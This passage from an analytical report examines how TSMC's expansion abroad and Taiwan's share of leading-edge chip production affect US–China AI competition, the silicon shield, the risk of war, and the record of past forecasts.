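| Arizona 3 | 2 and 1.6 nanometres | by the end of the decade | under construction |
| Arizona 4 | 2 and 1.6 nanometres | no date | TSMC sought a permit in January |
| Arizona 5 | 1.4 nanometres or newer | no date | ground broken on 4 December |
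| Kumamoto 2, Japan | 3 nanometres | 2028 | under construction |

Information on the manufacturing processes for the fourth and fifth Arizona plants comes from industry reports that MForum summarised in January, and TSMC may still change those processes. TSMC's first Japanese plant makes older kinds of chips, including some for cameras, and the plant it is building in Germany will make older kinds for cars and industry, so neither affects Taiwan's share of leading-edge chips.

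By the definition used here, no foreign TSMC plant makes leading-edge chips yet. The first Arizona plant uses a process from the 5-nanometre family, which is recent enough for Nvidia's Blackwell chips but two generations older than TSMC's newest. At the December ceremony, Apple's Tim Cook said he expected the plant to make more than 100 million chips for Apple products in 2026, and AMD's Lisa Su said her company had shipped millions of server processors from it. TradingCenter's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* (2026) notes that the plant's total output can't be calculated from these numbers, because chips vary in size and yield. As a rough guide, if Apple's chips measure about a square centimetre and a wafer gives 550 good ones, they would take about 15,000 wafers a month. TSMC's target for 3-nanometre production, all of it in Taiwan for now, is 165,000 wafers a month,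 according to Zeng.

TSMC's construction outside Taiwan now takes four to five quarters instead of about six, according to Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026), which cites Taiwan's Commercial Times. In January 2026 TSMC moved the start of production at its second Arizona plant from 2028 to the second half of 2027, and Wei said American customers had pressed for this, according to ANI's *TSMC advances Arizona Fab 2 mass production to second half of 2027*.

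The later plants are much less certain. In July, Wei said the schedule for the latest $100 billion would depend on the market. He also said he believed each customer's forecast of its own needs, but that the combined total was too high. If demand is lower than expected, the plants without dates are the easiest to delay.

TSMC is also considering building in Texas. The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026) reports that TSMC has told Texas officials that its decision on whether to build a $22.6 billion plant in Brazos County depends on a property-tax reduction. Separately, TSMC is discussing Elon Musk's proposed Terafab complex. Musk said that his own companies would operate Terafab and that TSMC might rent part of the site, but a week later Wei insisted that TSMC would have to run any plant there. Analysts at Morningstar estimate that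 matching Terafab's full planned scale would triple TSMC's capacity, according to Asianet Newsable's *Amid TSMC-Terafab Talks, Taiwan Said To Be Mulling Greater Curbs*. If TSMC built all of that in Texas, Taiwan would have about a third of the company's capacity. Morningstar hasn't included the project in its forecasts because the two sides haven't agreed on anything yet.

### Samsung, Intel and Rapidus

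Samsung makes its 2-nanometre phone processor, the Exynos 2600, in South Korea and is building a 2-nanometre plant in Taylor, Texas. The Texas plant's most important foreign customer is Tesla, which signed a $16.5 billion contract in July 2025 that runs through 2033. The contract is worth about $2 billion a year, less than TSMC's average weekly revenue. Samsung's share of foundry revenue fell from 16 per cent in 2022 to 6.5 per cent in early 2026, so the plant would need several more customers with contracts as large as Tesla's to change Taiwan's share noticeably.

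Intel makes its newest processors in Arizona with a process it calls 18A. Its Panther Lake laptop chip came to market in the first quarter of 2026. The US government bought about a tenth of the company in August 2025 and wants it to become a serious competitor to TSMC. Intel's own processors already count as American leading-edge output, but to take business from Taiwan, it would need to win large orders from companies that now use TSMC.

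Rapidus, a company backed by the Japanese government, made its first 2-nanometre test transistors in Hokkaido in July 2025 and planned volume production for 2027. It has never manufactured chips commercially and lacks the experience with older processes that TSMC and Samsung built up over decades. However, MForum reports that large Japanese customers are under pressure to order from it instead of TSMC.

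### The arithmetic of a share

Large investments outside Taiwan do not necessarily reduce its share by much, because Taiwan is expanding too. If Taiwan has a share s of output, multiplies its own output by a, and the rest of the world multiplies its output by b, the new share is

s × a / (s × a + (1 − s) × b)

Taiwan's share depends as much on how fast its own output grows as on how fast output grows elsewhere. If its share starts at 90 per cent, and its output doubles while everyone else's triples, its share falls to 1.8 / (1.8 + 0.3), or about 86 per cent. For the share to fall to 50 per cent, output elsewhere would have to grow 18-fold if Taiwan's doubled, or ninefold if Taiwan's stayed the same.

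TSMC's plans suggest rapid growth both in Taiwan and abroad. On its October call, the company said it would build 13 leading-edge and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years and another five or six abroad, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. If the plants are all about the same size, about 70 per cent of the new capacity will be in Taiwan.

Suppose these plants double TSMC's leading-edge capacity from 100 units, all in Taiwan, to 200. That would put 170 units in Taiwan and 30 abroad. If Taiwan's share starts at 90 per cent, Samsung, Intel and others have about 11 units today. If they don't grow, Taiwan's share falls to 81 per cent. If they double their output, it falls to 77, and if they triple it, to 73. TSMC's own foreign plants therefore lower Taiwan's share more than Samsung, Intel and Rapidus do together, unless those companies more than triple their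 output.

The calculation leaves out several things that would keep Taiwan's share higher for longer. TSMC's count mixes chip plants with packaging plants, and the foreign plants may be smaller or open later. TSMC is also adding 3-nanometre capacity in Taiwan without building a new plant, by converting machines from its 5-nanometre lines. United Daily News reports that TSMC expects its output of 2-nanometre chips to more than double in 2027, before any American plant can make them. The effect may reverse in the 2030s, since most of the ten Arizona plants would open after the current round of construction.

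### Projections compared with the plans

Most projections of regional shares are based on where chips are made, but they cover different manufacturing processes. *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024), by the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) and the Boston Consulting Group, defines "leading-edge" chips as those of 5 nanometres or smaller and "advanced" chips as those below 10 nanometres. Its projected share of 47 per cent for Taiwan in 2032 is for advanced chips.

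| Forecaster | Made | What it counts | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce | May 2023 | foundry share, 7, 5 and 3 nanometres | Taiwan from 80% to 66% in 2026 |
| IDC | October 2023 | 7 nanometres and below, by location | United States 11% in 2027 |
| SIA and Boston Consulting Group | May 2024 | capacity below 10 nanometres, by location | Taiwan 47% and United States 28% in 2032 |
| TrendForce | late 2025 | capacity for advanced processes, by location | United States 28% in 2030 |
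| Commercial Times | March 2026 | TSMC's own capacity, 2 nanometres and below | United States about 30% in 2030 |

Taipei Times reported the first TrendForce forecast, SemiMedia reported the later one, and IDC (2023) published its own. TrendForce and IDC both forecast an American share of 28 per cent, but TrendForce expects it two years earlier. TrendForce has also usually counted processes as old as 16 nanometres as advanced. If it did so here, the two figures are for different markets.

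The SIA based its projection on the projects that companies had announced by early 2024. TSMC was then planning to spend $65 billion on three Arizona plants. It has since quadrupled its planned investment and more than tripled the number of plants, which by itself would raise the American share above 28 per cent. But TSMC has also expanded its plans for Taiwan, and Intel has postponed its large Ohio project into the 2030s. The projection may therefore still be roughly right.

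The Commercial Times' figure of 30 per cent comes closest to a forecast for leading-edge chips. If TSMC makes 90 per cent of the world's chips at 2 nanometres and below in 2030, and 30 per cent of those in Arizona, Taiwan's share will be 63 per cent. If TSMC's share falls to 80 per cent, Taiwan's will be 56 per cent.

Arizona seems unlikely to have 30 per cent of TSMC's 2-nanometre capacity by 2030. Only the third Arizona plant has a target for making 2-nanometre chips this decade. That plant would provide 30 per cent of the capacity only if Taiwan had little more than two plants of the same size, and TSMC is already expanding 2-nanometre production at several in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung. If Taiwan had seven such plants, Arizona would need three. A 30 per cent share is more plausible in the early 2030s. TSMC's building plans suggest that Taiwan will make roughly 70 to 80 per cent of leading-edge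 chips in 2030.

The same newspaper expects plants outside Taiwan to have about 20 per cent of TSMC's total capacity by 2028. That figure includes the older processes in China, Japan and Germany, so it is consistent with Taiwan having a leading-edge share of over 80 per cent that year.

Trump has said he expects the United States to have 50 per cent of chip manufacturing by the end of his term in January 2029. On TSMC's schedule, only two of its Arizona plants will be in volume production by then. The SIA projected that the American share of manufacturing for all chips, old and new, would rise from 10 per cent in 2022 to 14 per cent in 2032. The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that Taiwanese investment in America can make a meaningful difference before the competition in AI reaches a decisive stage.

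### What keeps the newest processes at home

TSMC needs the Taiwanese government's approval for large investments abroad, and the government has long required the company's foreign plants to stay at least one generation behind its newest process in Taiwan. In late 2025, officials said the required gap was two generations. The government treats the technology as a national security matter, partly because it supposedly deters China.

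How much the stricter rule would delay Arizona depends on what counts as a generation. TSMC began making 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan at the end of 2025 and plans to start making 1.4-nanometre chips in 2028. If officials treat the 1.6-nanometre process in between as a separate generation, Arizona could make 2-nanometre chips from 2028. But TSMC describes the 1.4-nanometre process as one full step beyond 2 nanometres, so if officials count only full steps, Arizona would have to wait for the process after 1.4 nanometres, which will probably come after 2030.

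TSMC's commercial schedule already produces a similar delay. It began volume production at 3 nanometres in Taiwan in late 2022, and Arizona will follow almost five years later. The delay for 2 nanometres will be about four years if the third Arizona plant opens in late 2029. Research and trial production also remain in Taiwan, as Haver Analytics points out, so new processes start there even without a legal requirement.

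Making chips costs more abroad, but not enough to stop TSMC's expansion there. TSMC expects its foreign plants to lower its gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and by 3 to 4 later. If those plants provide a fifth of revenue by then, their margin would be 15 to 20 points below that of the Taiwanese plants. TSMC's overall margin was 67.7 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, so the foreign plants would still have a margin of roughly 50 per cent, which few manufacturers match.

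TSMC has no packaging plant in Arizona, and MForum doesn't expect the first to enter volume production before 2028. Until then, most wafers made there for AI chips have to be sent to Taiwan for packaging. A count by factory location would record these chips as American, although a blockade of Taiwan would stop their delivery just as it would stop delivery of chips made there. Taiwan's share of AI chip fabrication therefore understates how much the world depends on the island.

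Workers may be the hardest part of chip manufacturing to move from Taiwan. TSMC employs more than 3,500 people in Arizona, and the White House projects that its expansion there will create another 10,000 direct jobs. The Council on Foreign Relations names shortages of labour and water as physical limits on the plan. MForum's sources also mention maintenance difficulties, American labour law and differences in working culture.

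### What pushes production abroad

Wei said in January that he was worried Taiwan's electricity supply might not keep up with TSMC's expansion. The economics ministry replied that there was no need to worry but, according to ANI, gave no supporting figures. Oxford Analytica's *Taiwan’s semiconductor industry faces uncertainty abroad and structural constraints at home* says the industry is so short of workers that it will turn to humanoid robots.

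American subsidies cover part of the extra cost. TSMC received up to $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loans under the CHIPS Act, but the grants are only 2.5 per cent of the $265 billion it now plans to spend. A tax credit is worth much more. In 2025 Congress raised it from 25 to 35 per cent of the cost of a chip plant, so a $30 billion plant would get about $10 billion. The law as passed requires construction to begin before the end of 2026, which may be one reason TSMC broke ground on its fifth plant in December.

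The threat of tariffs gives chipmakers another reason to build plants in America. Under trade terms that the United States and Taiwan announced in January 2026, Taiwanese companies promised to invest at least $250 billion in America, and Taiwan promised credit guarantees of the same size. In return, the United States capped its general tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15 per cent and offered chipmakers exemptions from any separate chip tariffs. A company building an American plant can import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity free of those tariffs during construction, and up to 1.5 times its capacity once the plant is finished.

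These limits give chipmakers an incentive to build a certain amount in America and no more. A company that makes 100 wafers a month in the United States can import another 150 free of chip tariffs. To sell 250 a month there without paying any chip tariffs, it has to make 40 per cent of them in America. The US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, has said his goal is to move 40 per cent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to America. In February, Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, called that impossible.

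The exemption applies only to what a company sells in the United States, so it would move a smaller part of TSMC's total production. American customers account for about three quarters of TSMC's revenue. If all their chips went directly to the United States, 40 per cent of them would be 30 per cent of TSMC's output, the same as the Commercial Times' figure for 2-nanometre capacity. In practice, many of the chips go first to server factories in Taiwan, Mexico and elsewhere, so how the tariff treats chips inside finished servers could matter more to TSMC than the limits.

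## What the two forecasts imply for US–China competition

The gap between American and Chinese AI models can narrow or persist regardless of what happens to Taiwan's share of leading-edge chip manufacturing. Each combination of outcomes gives the US and Chinese governments different reasons to wait or to hurry.

### Four combinations of the forecasts

In the table, delay means each further year without a conflict over Taiwan.

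| Case | Who depends on whom | Who gains from delay |
|---|---|---|
| The gap persists, Taiwan's share stays high | American developers need Taiwan to keep their lead; Chinese developers need foreign chips and American models to learn from | the United States |
| The gap persists, Taiwan's share falls | American developers need Taiwan less; nothing changes for Chinese developers | the United States, more each year |
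| The gap narrows, Taiwan's share stays high | American developers need Taiwan just to stay level; Chinese developers rely more on their own chips and methods | China |
| The gap narrows, Taiwan's share falls | Both need Taiwan less | China if its own foundries take the share, neither side if Arizona does |

In the first case, which describes late 2026, American developers add far more chips every year than Chinese ones do, so each year of uninterrupted shipments increases their lead in compute. If the Chinese government thought AI would decide the contest between the two countries, it would have a reason to stop those shipments.

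If the American lead lasts, moving chip production to Arizona could make an attack on Taiwan more tempting to Beijing in the late 2020s and less tempting in the 2030s. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) argue in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that losing Taiwan's factories would slow American AI most before plants elsewhere can replace them, so Beijing may think it has less to gain from an attack the longer it waits. They doubt that the United States can become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. However, they expect politics to matter more to Beijing than AI does.

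If the gap narrows while Taiwan keeps its share, Chinese developers will have caught up through better methods, copying or large numbers of older-generation chips. China would then have no need to stop chip shipments from Taiwan and would benefit from waiting. The United States would still be exposed to a blockade, but its access to Taiwan's chips would no longer give it a lead.

In the fourth case, most of the share that Taiwan loses before 2030 goes to TSMC's plants abroad. Taiwan might lose the most, but those plants would make both countries' AI industries less dependent on the island, and the AI race would give neither country a reason to hurry.

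### The silicon shield

The silicon shield is the idea that the world's need for Taiwan's chips protects the island from attack. In one version, China is deterred because it needs the chips itself. According to the Stimson Center's 2022 *Semiconductors and Taiwan's "Silicon Shield"*, TSMC supplied about 70 per cent of the chips that China needed but could not make. An attack would have cut off that supply. In the other version, the United States might defend Taiwan to protect its own supply.

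Export controls have weakened the part of Taiwan's "silicon shield" that depends on China's need for Taiwanese chips. As Powers-Riggs and Bresnick point out, China has less to lose from a halt in Taiwan's leading-edge production if it can't buy the chips. Chinese self-sufficiency in chipmaking would weaken the shield further.

Sherry Hsiao, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in September 2026, points to the opposite effect. Chinese regulators are considering a rule that would stop companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from having advanced chips made at foreign foundries, including TSMC. A government that wanted Taiwan for its chip factories would be unlikely to push its own companies to do without them. Hsiao thinks Beijing's claim to the island has never rested on chips, and that the AI race has made Taiwan more important mainly to Washington.

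Hsiao's argument about Beijing's motive is convincing, but the losses from a war can still deter a government with a purely political aim. In a war over Taiwan, China would lose 11 per cent of its economic output in the first year and the United States 6.6 per cent, according to a Bloomberg estimate reported in The Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%*. Most of China's loss would have nothing to do with AI chips, so making its own would spare it only a small part.

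On the American side, the worry is that Washington will care less about Taiwan once the United States has its own chip factories. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* notes that the Trump administration aims to make domestically 40 per cent of the advanced chips America needs, and that meeting this goal would reduce American reliance on Taiwan. Eyck Freymann of the Hoover Institution thinks Taiwan sees the risk. In an interview reported by United Daily News in November 2026, he said Taiwan would help the United States spread out production, but not so far that America no longer needed the island.

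Konrad Young, a former research director at TSMC, doubts that countries would go to war for chips. He told an interviewer in October that Taiwan's allies have other reasons to help, such as its position in the island chain between China's coast and the open Pacific (NOWnews). He added that TSMC dislikes being called a shield, because a shield is usually the first thing to be hit. In *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, Goldstein (2026) sees dependence on Taiwan's chips as a danger for the United States.

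Young also raised the extreme possibility that, if China invaded, the United States might destroy TSMC's factories in Taiwan and rely on those in Arizona. That would make little sense today, since Freymann says the Arizona plants would shut down without Taiwanese help. It would make more sense if those plants could run on their own, so factories outside Taiwan could affect how the United States acts in a war as well as whether it fights.

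A lower share would also make a blockade a less effective threat. If Taiwan made 75% of leading-edge chips instead of 90%, a blockade would leave the world with 25% of its supply instead of 10%, or two and a half times as much. A modest fall in Taiwan's share could therefore protect American developers a good deal, provided that other countries can also package the chips.

The Arizona plants may weaken the US motive to defend Taiwan before they reduce the force of a blockade. A president could decide that the plants are sufficient as soon as they open, while most of their AI wafers still have to go to Taiwan for packaging. Domino Theory's *The Feedback Loop Driving the Taiwan Crisis* describes a similar problem on all sides, in which each government's precautions look like aggression to the others and provoke a response.

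### Why captured factories would be of little use

Pham and Scholten (2026) argue in *The Chain of Peace* that the deterrent is the whole production network behind TSMC. To make chips, an army that captured TSMC's plants would still need machines from the Netherlands and Japan, speciality chemicals from Japan, and design software from the United States and Europe. The governments of the supplying countries could all stop deliveries on the first day of an invasion.

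The plants would probably fail quickly without foreign spare parts and maintenance. A power cut at one gas supplier stopped TSMC's Arizona plant in 2025. A war would interrupt power, water, gases and chemicals at once, even if nobody bombed or sabotaged the plants.

China would also need TSMC's engineers after an invasion. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post, predicts that China would find it very hard to win their cooperation or rebuild such a workforce after a war. Captured equipment would still have some value, because the Chinese team that built an EUV prototype in Shenzhen used parts from old ASML machines and could learn a lot from dozens of new ones. That would help China in the 2030s but would not give it a supply of leading-edge chips soon after an invasion.

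The argument applies only to an invader who wants to use the factories. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick are concerned with one who wants to keep the United States from using them, and a ruined plant serves that purpose as well as a working one. The testudo offers no protection against such an invader, so protection has to come from the other losses a war would bring or from factories elsewhere.

### What a cut-off would do to AI development

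Bloomberg Economics (2026) modelled five futures for the Taiwan Strait, from war to rapprochement. It estimates that a war between the United States and China would cost the world economy about $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6 per cent of global output. Tom's Hardware reports that a study the chip industry commissioned in 2022 put the possible fall in American output at 11 per cent. The industry was seeking subsidies for American factories that year, which is a reason to prefer Bloomberg's lower figure for the United States.

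Neither figure covers the effect on AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that if China invaded Taiwan, Western AI would suffer far more than Chinese AI, and China might even gain a decisive advantage. The forum post on war timelines is less certain, noting that Chinese developers also use chips from Taiwan and that the United States would stop selling to them and crack down on smuggling. Which side came out ahead would depend on how fast each could increase its own chip production.

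Chip stocks allow a rough estimate of how much a halt in Taiwan's production would shorten the American lead. By the end of 2026 the United States should have at least 32 million H100-equivalents, if it had 16 million a year earlier and received 72 per cent of Nvidia's output in 2026. China should have about 3 million on its own territory. Suppose that Taiwan's production then stops, American developers get no new chips, and Chinese factories add a million H100-equivalents a year, slightly more than Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026. After 20 months, the American advantage in compute would have shrunk from 11-fold to 7-fold. If each doubling of compute is worth a little over three months, the American lead would have shortened by only about two months.

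In the cut-off, American developers would lose far more in absolute progress. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and better methods make it three times as effective each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Without new chips, only the threefold gain from methods remains, and progress falls to about 40 per cent of its usual pace (ln 3 / ln 15). Over 20 months, developers would lose about 12 months of progress, or about eight if methods improve tenfold a year. Companies could reduce the loss by moving chips from serving users to training, but they would also have fewer chips for the experiments that produce better methods.

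The American lead could survive an interruption of 20 months but probably not one of five years. If Chinese output started at a million H100-equivalents a year and doubled annually, China would match America's 32 million after about five years. It would catch up sooner if many American chips had worn out by then, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) puts the typical life of an AI chip at only a few years.

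At the other extreme, a three-week blockade would cut a year's production by about 6 per cent. Rhodium Group's *If China Attacks Taiwan* examines a minor conflict of several weeks separately from a major war, partly because the costs may jump between the two instead of rising smoothly.

Estimates of the likely interval differ widely. The forum post cites one report's estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a discussion in which world processor production falls to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years. Even 20 months looks optimistic for AI chips. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) finds that chip production already limits the growth of AI compute and that new capacity takes years to build, so there is little spare capacity.

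Redesigning and packaging AI chips may be harder than finding wafers for them. AI chips make up only a small fraction of the world's advanced logic dies, so plants outside Taiwan could make a good share of them if governments prioritized AI over phones and laptops. But designers would have to adapt their chips to Samsung's or Intel's processes, and the chips would still need packaging. Preparing alternative designs and packaging plants in peacetime could shorten a supply disruption more cheaply than building a full replacement for TSMC.

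Companies have been slow to prepare. Mickle reports in *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored* that national security officials warned executives from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and other companies in secret briefings that a Chinese blockade could choke their chip supply. Tom's Hardware reports that Apple and other large technology firms did not substantially speed up their commitments to buy American-made chips immediately after a July 2023 briefing. A company that adds a second supplier pays the whole extra cost, but its competitors and its country share the benefit in a crisis.

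### How likely an attack is

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, surveyed 447 strategists and foresight specialists from 72 countries in November and December 2025. About half were American, and roughly three quarters were over 50. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 70 per cent expected China to try to take Taiwan by force within ten years, though only 21 per cent strongly agreed. The share expecting an attempt had been 65 per cent a year earlier and 50 per cent the year before that.

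The same month, the RAND Forecasting Initiative estimated a 1 per cent chance of an invasion, blockade or attack on Taiwan's main island between 1 December 2025 and 1 June 2026.

The 70 per cent is the share of people who agreed with a statement, not the probability of an attack. People who put the chance at 55 per cent and people who put it at 95 per cent would both agree. If everyone who agreed put the chance above 50 per cent and everyone else put it below, the group's average estimate could be anywhere from 35 to 85 per cent.

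The periods also differ. A 1 per cent chance in every six months compounds to 18 per cent over ten years (1 − 0.99²⁰). A ten-year chance of 35 per cent requires only about 2 per cent per half-year, and 85 per cent requires 9. The most cautious reading of the Atlantic Council's survey is therefore not far from RAND's figure.

Forecasters also have no reason to expect the risk to stay constant. An invasion would need months of preparation that satellites could see, so forecasters who see none can safely give a very low probability for the next six months. But the lack of preparation now is little evidence about the risk in 2030. Xi has told China's armed forces to be ready to invade by 2027, though this does not mean he has decided to attack.

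Forecasts on Manifold, a website where people bet play money, were much higher than RAND's. The forum post quotes a 22 per cent chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 and a 37 per cent chance before 2030, or roughly 6 per cent per half-year. The post's author thinks the first figure is a bit high and has bet accordingly, but also thinks a war could easily begin for reasons unrelated to AI and complains that AI forecasts rarely allow for one. Leaving war out of a forecast that runs to the end of 2028 means leaving out a risk of about 4 per cent at RAND's rate and more than 20 per cent at Manifold's.

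### Who will build frontier models in 2035

The Council on Foreign Relations asked its members and partner institutes the broader question of how many actors will be able to build frontier models in 2035. It received 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June 2026, of which 237 covered every section. Brandt and Segal explain in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that respondents moved a slider from zero, for two or three capable actors, to 100, for dozens. Forty-six per cent chose the side with fewer actors and 54 per cent chose the side with more. Only a tenth chose a position near the middle.

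The small majority who expected dozens of actors comes from the oldest respondents. Of the 95 who were 65 or older, 32 per cent expected concentration, compared with about 57 per cent of the 129 aged 35 to 64. The sample was 84 per cent North American, and Brandt and Segal do not present it as representative.

In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, Brandt and Segal suggest that the two camps disagree about whether progress will keep requiring ever more compute, which few can afford, or breakthroughs will make frontier models smaller and cheaper. If progress keeps requiring more compute, the US–China gap will remain the most important comparison in 2035. If breakthroughs make frontier models smaller and cheaper, a six-month lead over China will matter less, because many others will also be close behind.

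The Atlantic Council's respondents were split almost evenly on which country will lead in technological innovation in 2036, with 47 per cent choosing the United States and 44 per cent China. They may still expect a large gap, because respondents on each side could think their chosen country will lead by a wide margin.

### Slowing down with a small lead

A country that pauses for safety testing can keep its lead only if the pause is shorter than the time its competitor needs to catch up. The right measure is therefore the forward-looking gap, which was about 11 months in July 2026 on scaling01's trend lines, when the backward-looking lag was about six months. A six-month American pause would have used up more than half of that gap. If the United States had the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for, the same pause would use up between a quarter and a half of it.

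The true figure may be somewhat larger, because Chinese developers would have fewer new models to copy while the Americans paused. But a single company could slow down for much less time than the whole country could, because another American company would overtake it long before a Chinese one did. OpenAI, for example, broke the record set by Google's Gemini 3 Pro only a month after that model's release.

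A small lead could instead make an agreement more attractive, because two countries at nearly the same level would each give up less by signing one. When the gap is large, the leader sees little need for an agreement, and the follower would be agreeing to stay far behind.

However, near-equality also makes cheating more rewarding. If inspectors need three months to discover a secret training programme, a country two months behind could take the lead before anyone noticed, while a country a year behind would still be behind when it was caught. Near-equals therefore need faster and more reliable inspections than unequal competitors.

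The two countries would also have very unequal stocks of chips, even if their models were equally capable. If an agreement collapsed, the side with ten times the compute could quickly pull ahead again. China would have reason to fear a collapse and might ask for more chips before signing.

Chip production would be easier to inspect if it stayed concentrated. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes compute as convenient to regulate because large numbers of chips are easy to detect and count, and their supply chain is narrow. The draft *International Agreement* estimates that TSMC makes most AI chips at probably only two or three plants. Moving some of that work to Arizona would add a few sites in a friendly country. Chinese production would be much harder to monitor, because Beijing built its factories to escape foreign control and would have to let foreign inspectors into them.

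Chinese self-sufficiency would also weaken the draft's main reward for joining. Only countries that joined could buy AI chips, and their purchases would normally be approved. This offer is worth most to China while its own factories fall far short of demand. On this reasoning, the late 2020s would be a better time for an agreement than the 2030s, even though the two countries' models may be closer in capability later. Better AI methods could make the agreement unworkable at any time, because a dangerous model would need fewer chips and inspectors would have to find smaller groups of them.

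Experts in the Council on Foreign Relations survey thought a deal between Washington and Beijing was the most likely route to a binding international agreement on AI, but more than 80 per cent expected countries' AI rules to remain fragmented in 2035.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI risks while the measured gap was about five to eight months. At their September meeting in Washington, they set up a regular dialogue on these risks and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed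 on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He did not say whether the incident channel was working yet (VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability*, 2026).

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. China's official news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said only that Xi had called for joint work to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Neither government has explained what counts as a major operation or how anyone would check compliance,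 according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

These agreements don't slow either side's progress in AI. Both governments benefit if a phone call prevents an accident from turning into a war, whoever is ahead. Limits on training would slow progress, but the announced terms include none. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its rules on the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent said the military understanding had nothing to do with competition, and that American developers had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

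Trump does not seem to think the lead is small. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that in September he refused to slow AI development and spoke of an American lead of a year or more, about twice the measured lag. The argument that the two countries should reach an agreement because they are nearly equal can influence a president only if he believes they are. Trump's remarks also count against the hope that a longer lead would automatically give time for safety, because he believed the US had one and still wanted to go faster.

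## How accurate such forecasts have been

Few forecasts of the capability gap or of Taiwan's share have reached their deadlines. Forecasters have a longer record on AI progress in general, which they have mostly underestimated. Their record on Chinese chip-making machines is very short, and in that case a crowd of forecasters expected more than happened.

### The 2022 tournament

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have answers, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares with the forecasts. The table shows the probabilities that the two groups gave to four results that AI systems had achieved by July 2025.

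| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The Brier score, a common measure of such forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25 either way. On these four results, the experts average 0.58 and the superforecasters 0.82, so both groups would have done better by answering 50 per cent every time.

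A bad score on one event proves little, because something with a 9 per cent chance still happens about one time in eleven. Four events are better evidence, but less so if they are closely linked. If the four results were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000, based on the superforecasters' probabilities. But all four depended largely on how fast language models improved, and a forecaster who misjudged that would probably miss every one. If the results were as closely linked as possible, the chance of all four would be 1 in 43.

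Testing whether forecasters' probabilities match reality takes many unrelated questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The probabilities generally matched how often the events happened, but forecasts on some highly consequential subjects were systematically biased.

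The tournament's forecasters underestimated some technologies but overestimated progress on hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Experts expected it to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts' advantage on AI did not extend to the other questions, and the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38.

Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The median of the group's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but still no more accurate than the trend rule. The simple rules did well in the tournament partly because many questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly. For the capability gap, a no-change forecast would be about seven months, the average since 2023. The rules may do worse on this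 question, because the gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

### LEAP's first answers

LEAP (2025) asked 277 experts, between 18 August and 15 September 2025, how likely AI was to solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem. There are seven of these mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize, and only one had been solved at the time. The experts gave a 20 per cent chance by 2030, according to the technology writer Bazir. The median expert gave a 60 per cent chance by 2040.

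On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. About 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with the company's Claude model. Specialists in Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer, confirmed the proof the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026).

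A 20 per cent forecast can be reasonable even if the event happens, but the timing makes this one look worse. If the experts had thought a solution equally likely in every year, 20 per cent by the end of 2030 would have meant only about 4 per cent in the first twelve months. They also answered just after AI had reached the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, so they had recent evidence of rapid progress.

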